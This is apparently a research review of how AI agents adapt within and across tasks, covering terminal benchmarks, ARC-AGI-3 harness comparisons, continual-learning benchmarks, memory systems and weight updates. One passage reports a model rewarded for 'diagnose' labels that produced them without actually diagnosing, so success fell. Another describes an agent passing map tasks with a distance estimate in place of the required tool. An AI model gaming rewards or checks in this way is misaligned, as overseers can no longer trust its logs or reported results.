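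A language model checked the reasoning after each discovery for signs that the agent had left the solution unused because it suspected a trap, and found none. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. In 45% of gpt-oss-120b's unused discoveries on Terminal-Bench it did, but the agent still continued with its original plan. As with the knowing-doing gap in the button game, stating the information in the reasoning was not enough to make the agent act on it. The hint tests also showed that information can influence a model without being mentioned in its reasoning, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the agent never considered the file.

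The agents could use the information when a prompt drew their attention to it. When gpt-oss-120b discovered the information, a prompt asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised its rate of use from 37% to 53%. Telling it to run the solution file raised the rate to 95%. On Terminal-Bench, the chance of using a discovered solution also rose with reasoning effort, from 18% at low effort to 46% at high effort.

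Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents fetch the information they expect and do not revise their plans in response to surprises. But an agent may leave an answer file alone for good reasons, such as a trained habit of doing the work itself. Ignoring the file also does no harm if the agent's own method works. Giving gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool lowered its use of the available solutions on a software repair benchmark from 17.4% to 11.3% but raised its success rate from 46.9% to 50.9%. Ignoring a shortcut is therefore weaker evidence of poor adaptation than repeating a command that has stopped working.

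### Reasoning effort, prompts and training

If agents fail at diagnosis, more reasoning between actions might help. Singh and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of three models on the first task set.

| Model | Effort | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 85.4% | 41.5% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 75.0% | 22.2% | 30% |
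| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 84.2% | 35.3% | 42% |
| Kimi-2.6 | None | 83.0% | 65.5% | 79% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% |
| Kimi-2.6 | High | 91.8% | 70.8% | 77% |

More reasoning effort improved adaptation in GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-2.6 solved more changed tasks at medium effort than with none, but it also solved more original tasks, so the share of its original performance that it kept hardly changed. High effort was slightly worse than medium. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning effort set to none, had the smallest gap between original and changed tasks of all seven models. A long chain of thought can therefore help an agent adapt, but it isn't required.

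The researchers also compared prompting with training, using the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on either 8,000 ordinary tasks or 4,000 ordinary tasks plus a changed version of each. They also wrote a prompt that makes the agent label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. All the results below are for tasks not used in training.

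| Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Trained on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Trained on ordinary and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same weights, with the purpose prompt | 61.3% | 32.6% | 53% |
| Trained on both with the purpose prompt | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Training on ordinary tasks made the model better at those tasks but no better or worse at handling changes. The adaptation gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model kept the same share of its successes when the tasks changed. Training that included changed tasks more than doubled that share, the largest improvement in the table.

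The purpose prompt gives some general advice, such as diagnosing the cause after a failure, but no facts about any particular change, so most of its effect should be elicitation. Its gain of 3.1 points on changed tasks is small and could be due to chance, since with 1,120 runs in each condition the standard error of the difference is about 2 points if the runs are independent. Training with the prompt from the start added a further 5.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance variation between individual runs, but a second training run might have given a different result. The prompt was also tested only on a model that had already trained on changed tasks, and it might help less with one that had not.

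Rewarding the model for behaviour that looked adaptive did little more. One scheme gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a command labelled "diagnose" or "revise". The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 32% to 88%, but the model's success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. Frequent "diagnose" labels in a log are therefore not proof that the agent diagnosed anything.

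Singh and colleagues caution that their tests cover only recovery from curated changes in terminal tasks, so the results do not establish how agents would cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. Language models built and judged much of the test, which may have introduced biases that the checks missed. The cost of training also limited the study to a few models and settings.

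### Games without instructions

In the terminal tasks, the agent knows its goal and has to give up a wrong assumption about how to reach it. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent is not told the goal or the rules. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper presenting the benchmark, reports that its designers ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level after the first. A high score is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

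The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the upper-median number among first-time human players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. If h is 40, an agent that takes 50 actions scores 0.64, one that takes 80 scores 0.25, and one that takes 400 scores 0.01. Reasoning and other internal computation cost nothing. Later levels count for more in a game's score, according to *Schema* (2026), and official evaluations use 55 games that the foundation does not release for general use.

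Squaring the ratio means that an agent can score low by succeeding slowly as well as by failing. It also puts 100% well above typical human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the 25 public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal scaffold in which the model chooses what to write in its notes and carry forward.

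Because this scaffold is meant to be the same for every developer's model, most of the rise probably comes from differences in the weights. The newer models are better at exploring a game, recording what they find and acting on it. It is less clear what they learned in training that made this possible. The benchmark's designers believe that developers' models had trained on material closely resembling the earlier ARC puzzles, partly because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour codes without being told them. Models could also have trained on material resembling the new games, since anyone can play the public ones. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, and The Decoder names targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. Practice on similar games would help a model guess the rules of a new one, but the model would still have to play to find out which guesses were right.

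### One model on two scaffolds

The foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra on a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's methods for managing context. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces long histories with summaries (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
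|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference in scores comes from the scaffold. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep more of what it has worked out, but doesn't tell it the rules of any game. An agent that forgets why it made its last move has to reconstruct the game from its notes on every turn. This may be why more reasoning helped so much on the Standard harness, apart from the odd result at low effort, and made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The better score also cost less, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 at maximum effort.

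OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but the foundation's later tests of Astra suggest the same effect.

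Neither comparison shows how much each of the two features contributes. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. This suggests that the handling of the game's history matters a good deal. Turning on one feature at a time would show how much each contributes.

Comparisons that change both the model and the scaffold are harder to interpret. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable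 if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The Standard harness is better for comparing model weights, but the Provider Adapter may be more informative for a customer who will use OpenAI's context management.

Astra's play is good evidence of adaptation within a task, because neither the prompt nor the scaffold contains the rules of each game. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned next. In another test, where it could write code, it built a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by varying their outputs and do not update a predictive model of their environment. Astra's notes and program are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim.

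The games have fixed rules and definite goals, however, and ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that comparing an agent's action count with people's does not directly test whether its reasoning changes appropriately when the task does. An evaluator could test this by letting an agent solve a level, secretly swapping two of the controls and having it replay the level. The number of extra actions, compared with a replay in which nothing changed, would measure how efficiently the agent adapted. An agent with detailed notes might do worse at first than one with none, because its notes on the controls would be wrong.

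## Measuring whether experience from earlier tasks improves later ones

An agent that works out the rules of a game by playing it has adapted within one task, but it may not do better on the next. To measure improvement across tasks, evaluators give an agent a series of tasks and compare it with a stateless baseline, the same agent with nothing carried over. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much stored experience helps. It helps most when the tasks share facts that the model could not have known in advance. It can lower an agent's score when the tasks have little in common, when the agent stores early mistakes as lessons, or when the facts change.

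### Scoring an agent against itself

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six series of problems, on software repair, radio monitoring, disease survival, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. The problems in a series share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. An agent works through them in order and can use what it learned earlier. For the stateless baseline, the researchers clear the agent's memory before each problem.

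If r_t is the agent's reward on problem t, its gain on that problem is

g_t = r_t (with experience) − r_t (stateless).

Rewards in different series have different scales, so the benchmark also divides the average gain by the headroom, which is the most the agent could have gained:

normalised gain = (mean reward with experience − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward).

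Here is an invented series of four problems with a maximum reward of 1.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With experience | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Stateless | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The headroom is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the normalised gain is 0.20/0.65, or 31%. The gain on problem 1 should be zero, apart from chance, because the agent has no experience yet. A stronger agent that scored 0.8 on every problem in both conditions would get more reward but would have learned nothing from the series.

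A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly, so anyone choosing an agent needs to know both its gain and its reward. On the disease series, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems tested but the lowest reward. Its notes improved on a very bad baseline, but its forecasts were still worse than predicting the study's average survival rate for every group of patients.

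Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for a valid series:

- There must be headroom. If a model can already do the problems from its training, a better model and a better learner will look the same.
- The problems must share a structure that the agent can discover and reuse, and nobody may tell the agent what it is.
- Earlier problems must produce evidence that helps on later ones, such as error messages or test failures.

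A series of problems taken from an ordinary benchmark doesn't meet these conditions, because benchmark designers usually choose problems that are varied and independent. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the tasks were realistic and that a system with memory should improve at them.

### A database that changes halfway

In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers abbreviated the column names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

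On a question about the number of verified purchases of electronics, an agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. A stateless agent needs two or three queries and earns 0.87 or 0.80, so memory adds little. Memory adds much more when the stateless agent would have answered wrongly or run out of queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero without its history, and much of its gain came from avoiding those zeros.

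The table shows total rewards out of 40 for seven of the systems. "Full history" means the whole record of earlier problems stays in the context.

| System | Stateless | With experience | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 | 22.1 | 13.9 | 44% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 36% |
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 25% |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 24% |
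| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 19% |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 11% |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 7% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps one long conversation and compacts it as it grows. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. Both perform better here than using the full history.

The stateless scores for GPT-5.4 differ between systems, even though the model is the same and carries no memory between tasks. Some of the difference comes from the scaffolds and some from chance, because the researchers ran each baseline only once. Their error ranges don't include this variation between runs. Measured against the 5.5 points that GPT-5.4 scored statelessly in the full-history system, Mem0's gain would be 11.7 points instead of 12.9.

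Averaged over all six series, the full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. Claude Code followed with 23.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms systems built to manage memory. The comparison is cleaner when the model stays the same. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1%, about the same as Mem0 (20.2%) and more than OpenAI's Codex agent (14.6%), ACE (8.6%) and the notepad (7.8%). ACE cost the most, at about $63 for all six series compared with $18 for the full history.

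A full history keeps everything, whereas a summary can lose a column name that a later question needs. But these series have between 12 and 120 problems. An agent that worked for months would accumulate more history than fits in its context and would have to leave some of it out.

### Beliefs that agents keep or drop too easily

Asawa and colleagues write that agents commonly cling to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers are wrong. Their measurements don't isolate this fault. The closest measurement divides normalised gain into "stability" and "plasticity". Stability is the part earned on the first problem after each change in conditions, when the agent has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the part earned on all the other problems.

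In a series of 40 questions with one change in the middle, stability would depend on just two questions, one of which is the first, asked before the agent has any experience. A low score could also mean that the agent trusted an outdated belief, forgot a useful one or never formed it.

The researchers describe two failures in detail, both of other kinds. In the sales series, an agent overreacted to the latest result. It decided it had been overestimating demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 sales a year for the next five years. One round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast 321 sales, rising to 580.

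In the disease series, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a study that lacked the variables defining 28 of them. Earlier studies had included relevant variables, but the agent decided the 28 groups belonged to a different kind of study and gave them all the same survival rates, which earned almost no reward. The terminal agents that found a complete solution but didn't use it behaved similarly.

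A direct test of rigid beliefs could change a fact that the agent learned in earlier tasks. The evaluator would count how many problems the agent attempts before its answers reflect the new fact, and compare that number with the count for a fresh agent that never learned the old one.

### What memory systems store

Memory systems differ in what they write down and in how much of it they show the model later.

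| What the agent keeps | Example | How later tasks use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attempts | Full history | Everything stays in the context while it fits |
| Reflections | Reflexion | The next attempt at the same task includes them |
| Extracted facts | Mem0 | A search retrieves the most relevant ones |
| Workflows from successful tasks | Agent Workflow Memory | All of them go into the context |
| Lessons from successes and failures | ReasoningBank | A search retrieves the most relevant ones |
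| A playbook of strategies | ACE | The agent reads it before acting |
| Skills, which are documents with instructions for a type of task | Skill libraries | The agent opens the ones it needs |

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) updates its playbook after each problem. One model call draws lessons from the attempt and its feedback, and another turns them into additions or edits to single entries. The rest of the playbook stays the same, which avoids losing detail, as can happen when a model repeatedly rewrites a whole prompt.

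GEPA also has a model read records of attempts and the feedback on them. The model then proposes a revised prompt, which GEPA tests on sample tasks. GEPA keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the tasks and develops further versions from them. Developers usually run it before deployment, so it produces a better starting prompt rather than a record that grows while the agent works.

Either method can produce facts that the agent learned from its environment, such as "Electronics prices are in cents," or general advice, such as "Check the units before answering." If the advice raises the score, most of the effect is elicitation. An evaluator can tell the two kinds of text apart by testing them with a different database, where the advice should still help but the fact about cents should be useless or harmful.

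*SkillLearnBench* (2026) compared several ways to write skills and found that further rounds of revision helped mainly when the feedback came from outside the agent. Agents that used only their own feedback did not keep improving, similar to what happened with the models that reviewed their own answers without new information.

### Meeting the same request again

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports one of the more favourable results. Its agents handled requests from simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, an external memory stored one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". The agents went through 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next.

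Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it received feedback only on whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Almost all of the improvement came on tasks the agents had already seen. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory and 9 with corrections. By the fourth round, it solved 23 with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 22 tasks without memory and 26 with corrections in the first round, and 48 with corrections by the fourth. Towards the end of the first round, the store already held rules from dozens of other tasks, but success on new tasks stayed close to the baseline. The experiment therefore shows little adaptation across tasks.

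Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory was not just a store of answers, because the simulated customers varied what they said and each model improved when it read the other's rules. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules from Claude Sonnet 5, better than with its own. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, and a stored answer would also help any model that could read it. The result is still useful to a bank whose customers keep asking for the same things, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would handle a new kind of request.

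The researchers also ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. Unlike real feedback, the feedback they used was always correct.

### Skill libraries and plain context

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience carries over to different tasks. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) from easy to hard, so that later tasks could reuse earlier skills. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise documents in its skill library. The baseline agent started every task with an empty library and no history.

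The agents with experience did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field when the researchers counted only tasks with valid answers in both conditions, and in 13 when they counted all tasks. The gains varied widely. GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 0.379 to 0.614 in healthcare but only from 0.718 to 0.723 in office work.

The researchers then removed the skill library for two models in three fields and left the history and feedback in the context. The average rewards over those six combinations were:

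| Condition | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Every task on its own | 0.465 |
| History and feedback, no skill library | 0.569 |
| History, feedback and skill library | 0.568 |

Experience from earlier tasks improved performance on later ones, but on average the skill library added no further improvement. The library was more useful for tasks with a fixed procedure or a strict output format, while the plain history often did better on open-ended tasks. *SkillLearnBench* found a similar division and reports that learned skills can lower performance on open-ended tasks. A larger library also did not indicate better learning. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less often.

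Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format the grader accepts. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions that required an exact match, but only from 0.396 to 0.521 on open-ended healthcare questions, where another model graded the answers against a list of criteria. Learning a format from feedback is adaptation, but it will not help a user who wants better medical judgment.

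### What the tasks have in common

Notes from an earlier task can help with a later one only if the two tasks have something in common, which explains some of the disagreement between studies. *AdMem* (2026) reports that long-term memory helps when similar situations recur, but that transferred information can otherwise cause more confusion than it removes.

Hu (2026) evaluated ACE on two benchmarks, AppWorld and Toolathlon, in a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis titled *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*. AppWorld tasks reuse the same everyday apps, so experience with one task should help with others. Toolathlon tasks are harder and more varied, and agents using ACE did not consistently outperform agents that did not adapt on them.

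Hu also tried to improve ACE by giving the part that edits the playbook its own memory. Neither of the two versions tested reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, one version produced a much longer playbook and did worse. This is evidence against adding another layer of memory, but it doesn't call ACE's original gains on AppWorld into question.

An agent that assumes each failure is its own fault may also write a lesson about something it did correctly. Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks and found a problem with the benchmark itself in every one. For only 35 of them, Hu also found evidence that the agent was at fault. Such problems are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole, since the audit covered the tasks that agents failed most often.

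A lesson can also be right for one type of task and wrong for another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair programs with several families of bugs, such as boundary or ordering errors. The agent could save 360-character rules, and tests had to confirm that each rule helped on the family it came from.

An agent that never saved a rule scored 0.775 on average, and one that applied its saved rule to every family scored 0.713. When the researchers recalculated the second score with the same rule and the same repaired programs, but applied the rule only to its own family, the average was 0.816. Using the rule on its own family therefore raised the average by 0.041, and using it on the other families lowered it by 0.103.

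In 27 further series with tasks in random order, the agent with memory divided by task family beat the agent without updates by 0.055, so the advantage did not depend on one arrangement of tasks. However, the benchmark labels every task with its family. An office agent would have to work out whether a leave request belongs in the same family as expense claims.

These results support the objection in *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) that many benchmarks use simple streams of tasks with little analysis of how the tasks relate. The paper's benchmark uses controlled streams in coding, research and language reasoning. Without such control, a gain of zero could mean either that the agent failed to learn or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones.

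### Task order and chance

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks. The researchers ran each experiment three times and also shuffled the tasks, while earlier studies had mostly reported one run in a fixed order.

On the WebArena benchmark, GPT-5-mini without memory succeeded on 54.8% of tasks. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3% with the tasks in their usual order, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). In one shuffled order, ReasoningBank lowered the rate to 49.8%, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 49.1%.

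The usual order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but under 40% of those after the first 150. Early successes may give a memory system sound examples to build on, whereas an agent that starts with hard tasks has more failures to explain and more chances to explain them wrongly. *ContinualSkillBench* also orders its tasks from easy to hard, so its favourable results may depend partly on that order.

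Memory also made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On map tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 points with ReasoningBank.

The map tasks show how this can happen. When the map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a lesson and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner. The agent retrieved this lesson more often in runs where it had saved it earlier.

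Suppose a series has 100 tasks, and a bad lesson lowers the agent's chance of success by 10 percentage points on every task after the agent saves it. The agent would lose 9.5 successes on average if it saved the lesson after task 5, but only 2 if it saved it after task 80. Two runs of the same system would then differ by 7.5 points in average success rate because the agent happened to save the lesson earlier in one of them.

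Other lessons were sensible but impossible to follow. They repeatedly recommended using an API (a direct connection between programs), although the agent could only use a browser. Some recommended asking the user for confirmation when no user was there to answer. Ye and colleagues gave the program that wrote the lessons more information about the environment, the errors and the grading rules. This raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% with the tasks in the same shuffled order, but the agent with no memory still scored higher.

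Lessons about how to use a website also help less when the model already browses well. ReasoningBank had reported that memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks, but GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% on those tasks with no memory.

Memory can help strong models too. In the bank experiment, corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 points and Mistral Large's by 10.6. A model can't work out from general skill alone which rule a particular bank applies, so the stronger model still had something to learn.

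One remedy is to test a lesson before keeping it. Wang (2026), in a company technical report titled *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that successive improvements built on one another only when the optimisation loop also checked whether the agent had got worse at things it could do before. Cheng and colleagues used a similar check, but it covered only the families the agent had already met, so a rule could pass and then do harm on the next family.

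### Notes that have gone out of date

A note that is correct when the agent writes it can be wrong a month later. In the database series, the researchers changed the database after question 20. They added a column with updated electronics prices but left the old column in place. They also moved the musical instrument attributes to a new table and kept an incomplete copy of the old table under a different name.

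A query that uses the old name of the attributes table will fail, and the agent can see from the error that its note is wrong. But a query on the old price column will still run and return believable prices. An agent that trusts its note will then give a wrong answer after a single query, while an agent without notes would look through the columns and might notice the new one.

The expense agent would face both situations if its vendor switched the date box to month first. If the agent followed its saved note, "day before month", the system would reject some entries and silently misfile others. The rejections could prompt the agent to correct its note, but it would get no warning if all its claims were from the first days of each month.

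The harm an outdated note does depends on how long the agent keeps using it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without a note, 90% with a correct note and 20% with an outdated one, and the fact recorded in the note changes halfway through 100 tasks.

| What the agent does | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 60 |
| Never revises its note | 55 |
| Corrects its note five tasks after the change | 86.5 |

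Compared with an agent that has no memory, the agent that never revises its note succeeds on 15 more tasks before the change and 20 fewer after it, so it does worse overall. Its average over the whole series would hide this pattern. Reporting the gain separately for the tasks before and after the change would show +30 points and then −40.

Adding a new note does not solve the problem if the old one stays. A search for "date format" could return both "day before month" and "month before day", with nothing to show which is current. Replacing the old note avoids this but loses the old rule, which the agent may need again if the vendor reverses the change. Dating both notes and marking the older one as no longer valid keeps the old rule available without presenting it as current.

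The agent also needs some way to check a note. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied an agent that stored everything it knew as notes and scripts in a directory. It reports that stale memory hurt later play, that the damage could be repaired, and that the agent carried its rules forward but discarded the scripts that had established them. An agent that keeps only the rule cannot rerun the original check when the environment changes. Likewise, an agent using the expense system could save a test with its note. It would enter a date such as the 25th, see whether the system accepts it, and only then file the claims whose dates could be read either way.

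## Choosing between stored text and weight updates for lasting learning

The expense agent's note, "day before month", is text that a person can read, correct or delete. The agent could instead learn the rule through a weight update and then write the day first without a note in its context. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these two methods using a small model that worked through series of related tasks. It succeeded on 28.8% of attempts without adaptation, 37.0% with weight updates, 49.4% with records of past attempts in its context, and 51.6% with both. Weight updates have done better in other experiments, and the better choice seems to depend on what the agent has to learn.

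### How the two stores differ

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of storing experience by speed, capacity and risk of interference. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds another criterion, which is how easily a person can inspect or undo what an agent has stored. The table combines their main points.

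| | Stored text | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ready for the next task | Needs training, often on many attempts |
| Capacity | Limited in the context, but an external memory can keep growing | Limited by the number of weights |
| Cost per use | The model must process the text each time | No extra text to process |
| Forgetting | A search can miss a note, or a summary can drop it | An update can damage other abilities |
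| Inspection | A person can read each note | The stored facts are not readable |
| Reversal | Delete or restore one note | Restore earlier weights, which also undoes later learning |

Suppose an agent keeps 50,000 tokens of history in its context and calls the model 20 times per task. The model then processes a million tokens of history per task. Caching earlier results reduces this computation but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still has to use the history to generate each new token. A weight update requires computation only once. If it takes as much as processing the history for 200 tasks, it starts to save computation after 200 tasks, provided the lesson is still true by then.

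Text is also easier to move to another model. In the bank experiment, Mistral Large improved when given rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had produced. A weight update is specific to one model, so a user who switches models usually has to train again.

### Why weight updates cause forgetting

A network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can destroy an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

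A model with two weights shows how training on one task can damage performance on another. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. On task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model already gives. On task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Training on task B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The model now solves task B, but its answer on task A has risen from 2 to 4.

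Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two tasks would find them. Mixing old data with new is one of the workarounds that AI companies use, according to Transformer. It requires the developer to keep suitable old data and pay to train on it again.

Another workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA leaves it alone and uses

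W′ = W + BA,

where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Unloading the adapter restores the original model, but an adapter trained on many tasks can still forget the earlier ones.

### How weight updates work

**Fine-tuning** trains a model on examples of the desired output, using gradient descent to make the right next token in each example slightly more probable. To teach the date rule, a developer could use a few hundred correctly completed claims.

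**GRPO** needs a way to score attempts but doesn't need examples of right answers. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

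**Self-distillation** uses the same model, or a recent copy of it, as student and teacher. The student makes an attempt without help. The teacher receives extra information, such as a successful attempt or an error message, and calculates what it would have written at each point. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student can behave as if it had the extra information.

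Suppose the student gives the month-first date a probability of 80% and the day-first date 20%. The teacher has seen "invalid entry" and gives them 10% and 90%. One measure of their disagreement, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each student probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the teacher's and adds the results:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36.

If an update brings the student to 50% for each date, the disagreement falls to 0.51.

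**Test-time training** can update a model's weights just before it answers a question, using similar texts, the question's few-shot examples or practice problems that resemble the question. Most such methods then reset the weights, so the update doesn't help with the next question. Others keep updating the weights over a stream of inputs. Transformer describes Google's Titans design as a frozen core model with a small memory module, whose weights change when something surprising happens.

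| Method | Where the lesson comes from | What usually happens to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Examples of right outputs | Kept |
| GRPO | Scores for the model's attempts | Kept |
| Self-distillation | The model's own predictions with extra information | Kept |
| Test-time training for one input | The input or material related to it | Discarded after the input |
| Online test-time training | A stream of inputs | Kept |

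The training rule alone doesn't determine whether learning lasts. A developer can run reinforcement learning on a single hard problem and then discard the new weights, or run test-time training for months without resetting the weights.

### One model in four environments

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks from four environments, with its reasoning mode off. The agent repaired a Python library called xarray (22 tasks), organised files through the apps in AppWorld (21), measured temperatures in a simulated laboratory (22), and corrected queries for a financial database (44). The researchers ran each environment's tasks in five random orders.

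Only the agent's first 16 attempts at each task counted towards its score. It learned from the results, then made further attempts at the same task and learned from those before moving on. The stored text consisted of complete records of past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tested 14 methods: four rules for choosing which attempts to keep, two kinds of weight update, and every pairing of a rule with an update.

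The table gives success rates for the best of the four rules, which kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding them when space ran out. SDPO is the self-distillation method.

| Method | Software repair | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
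| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
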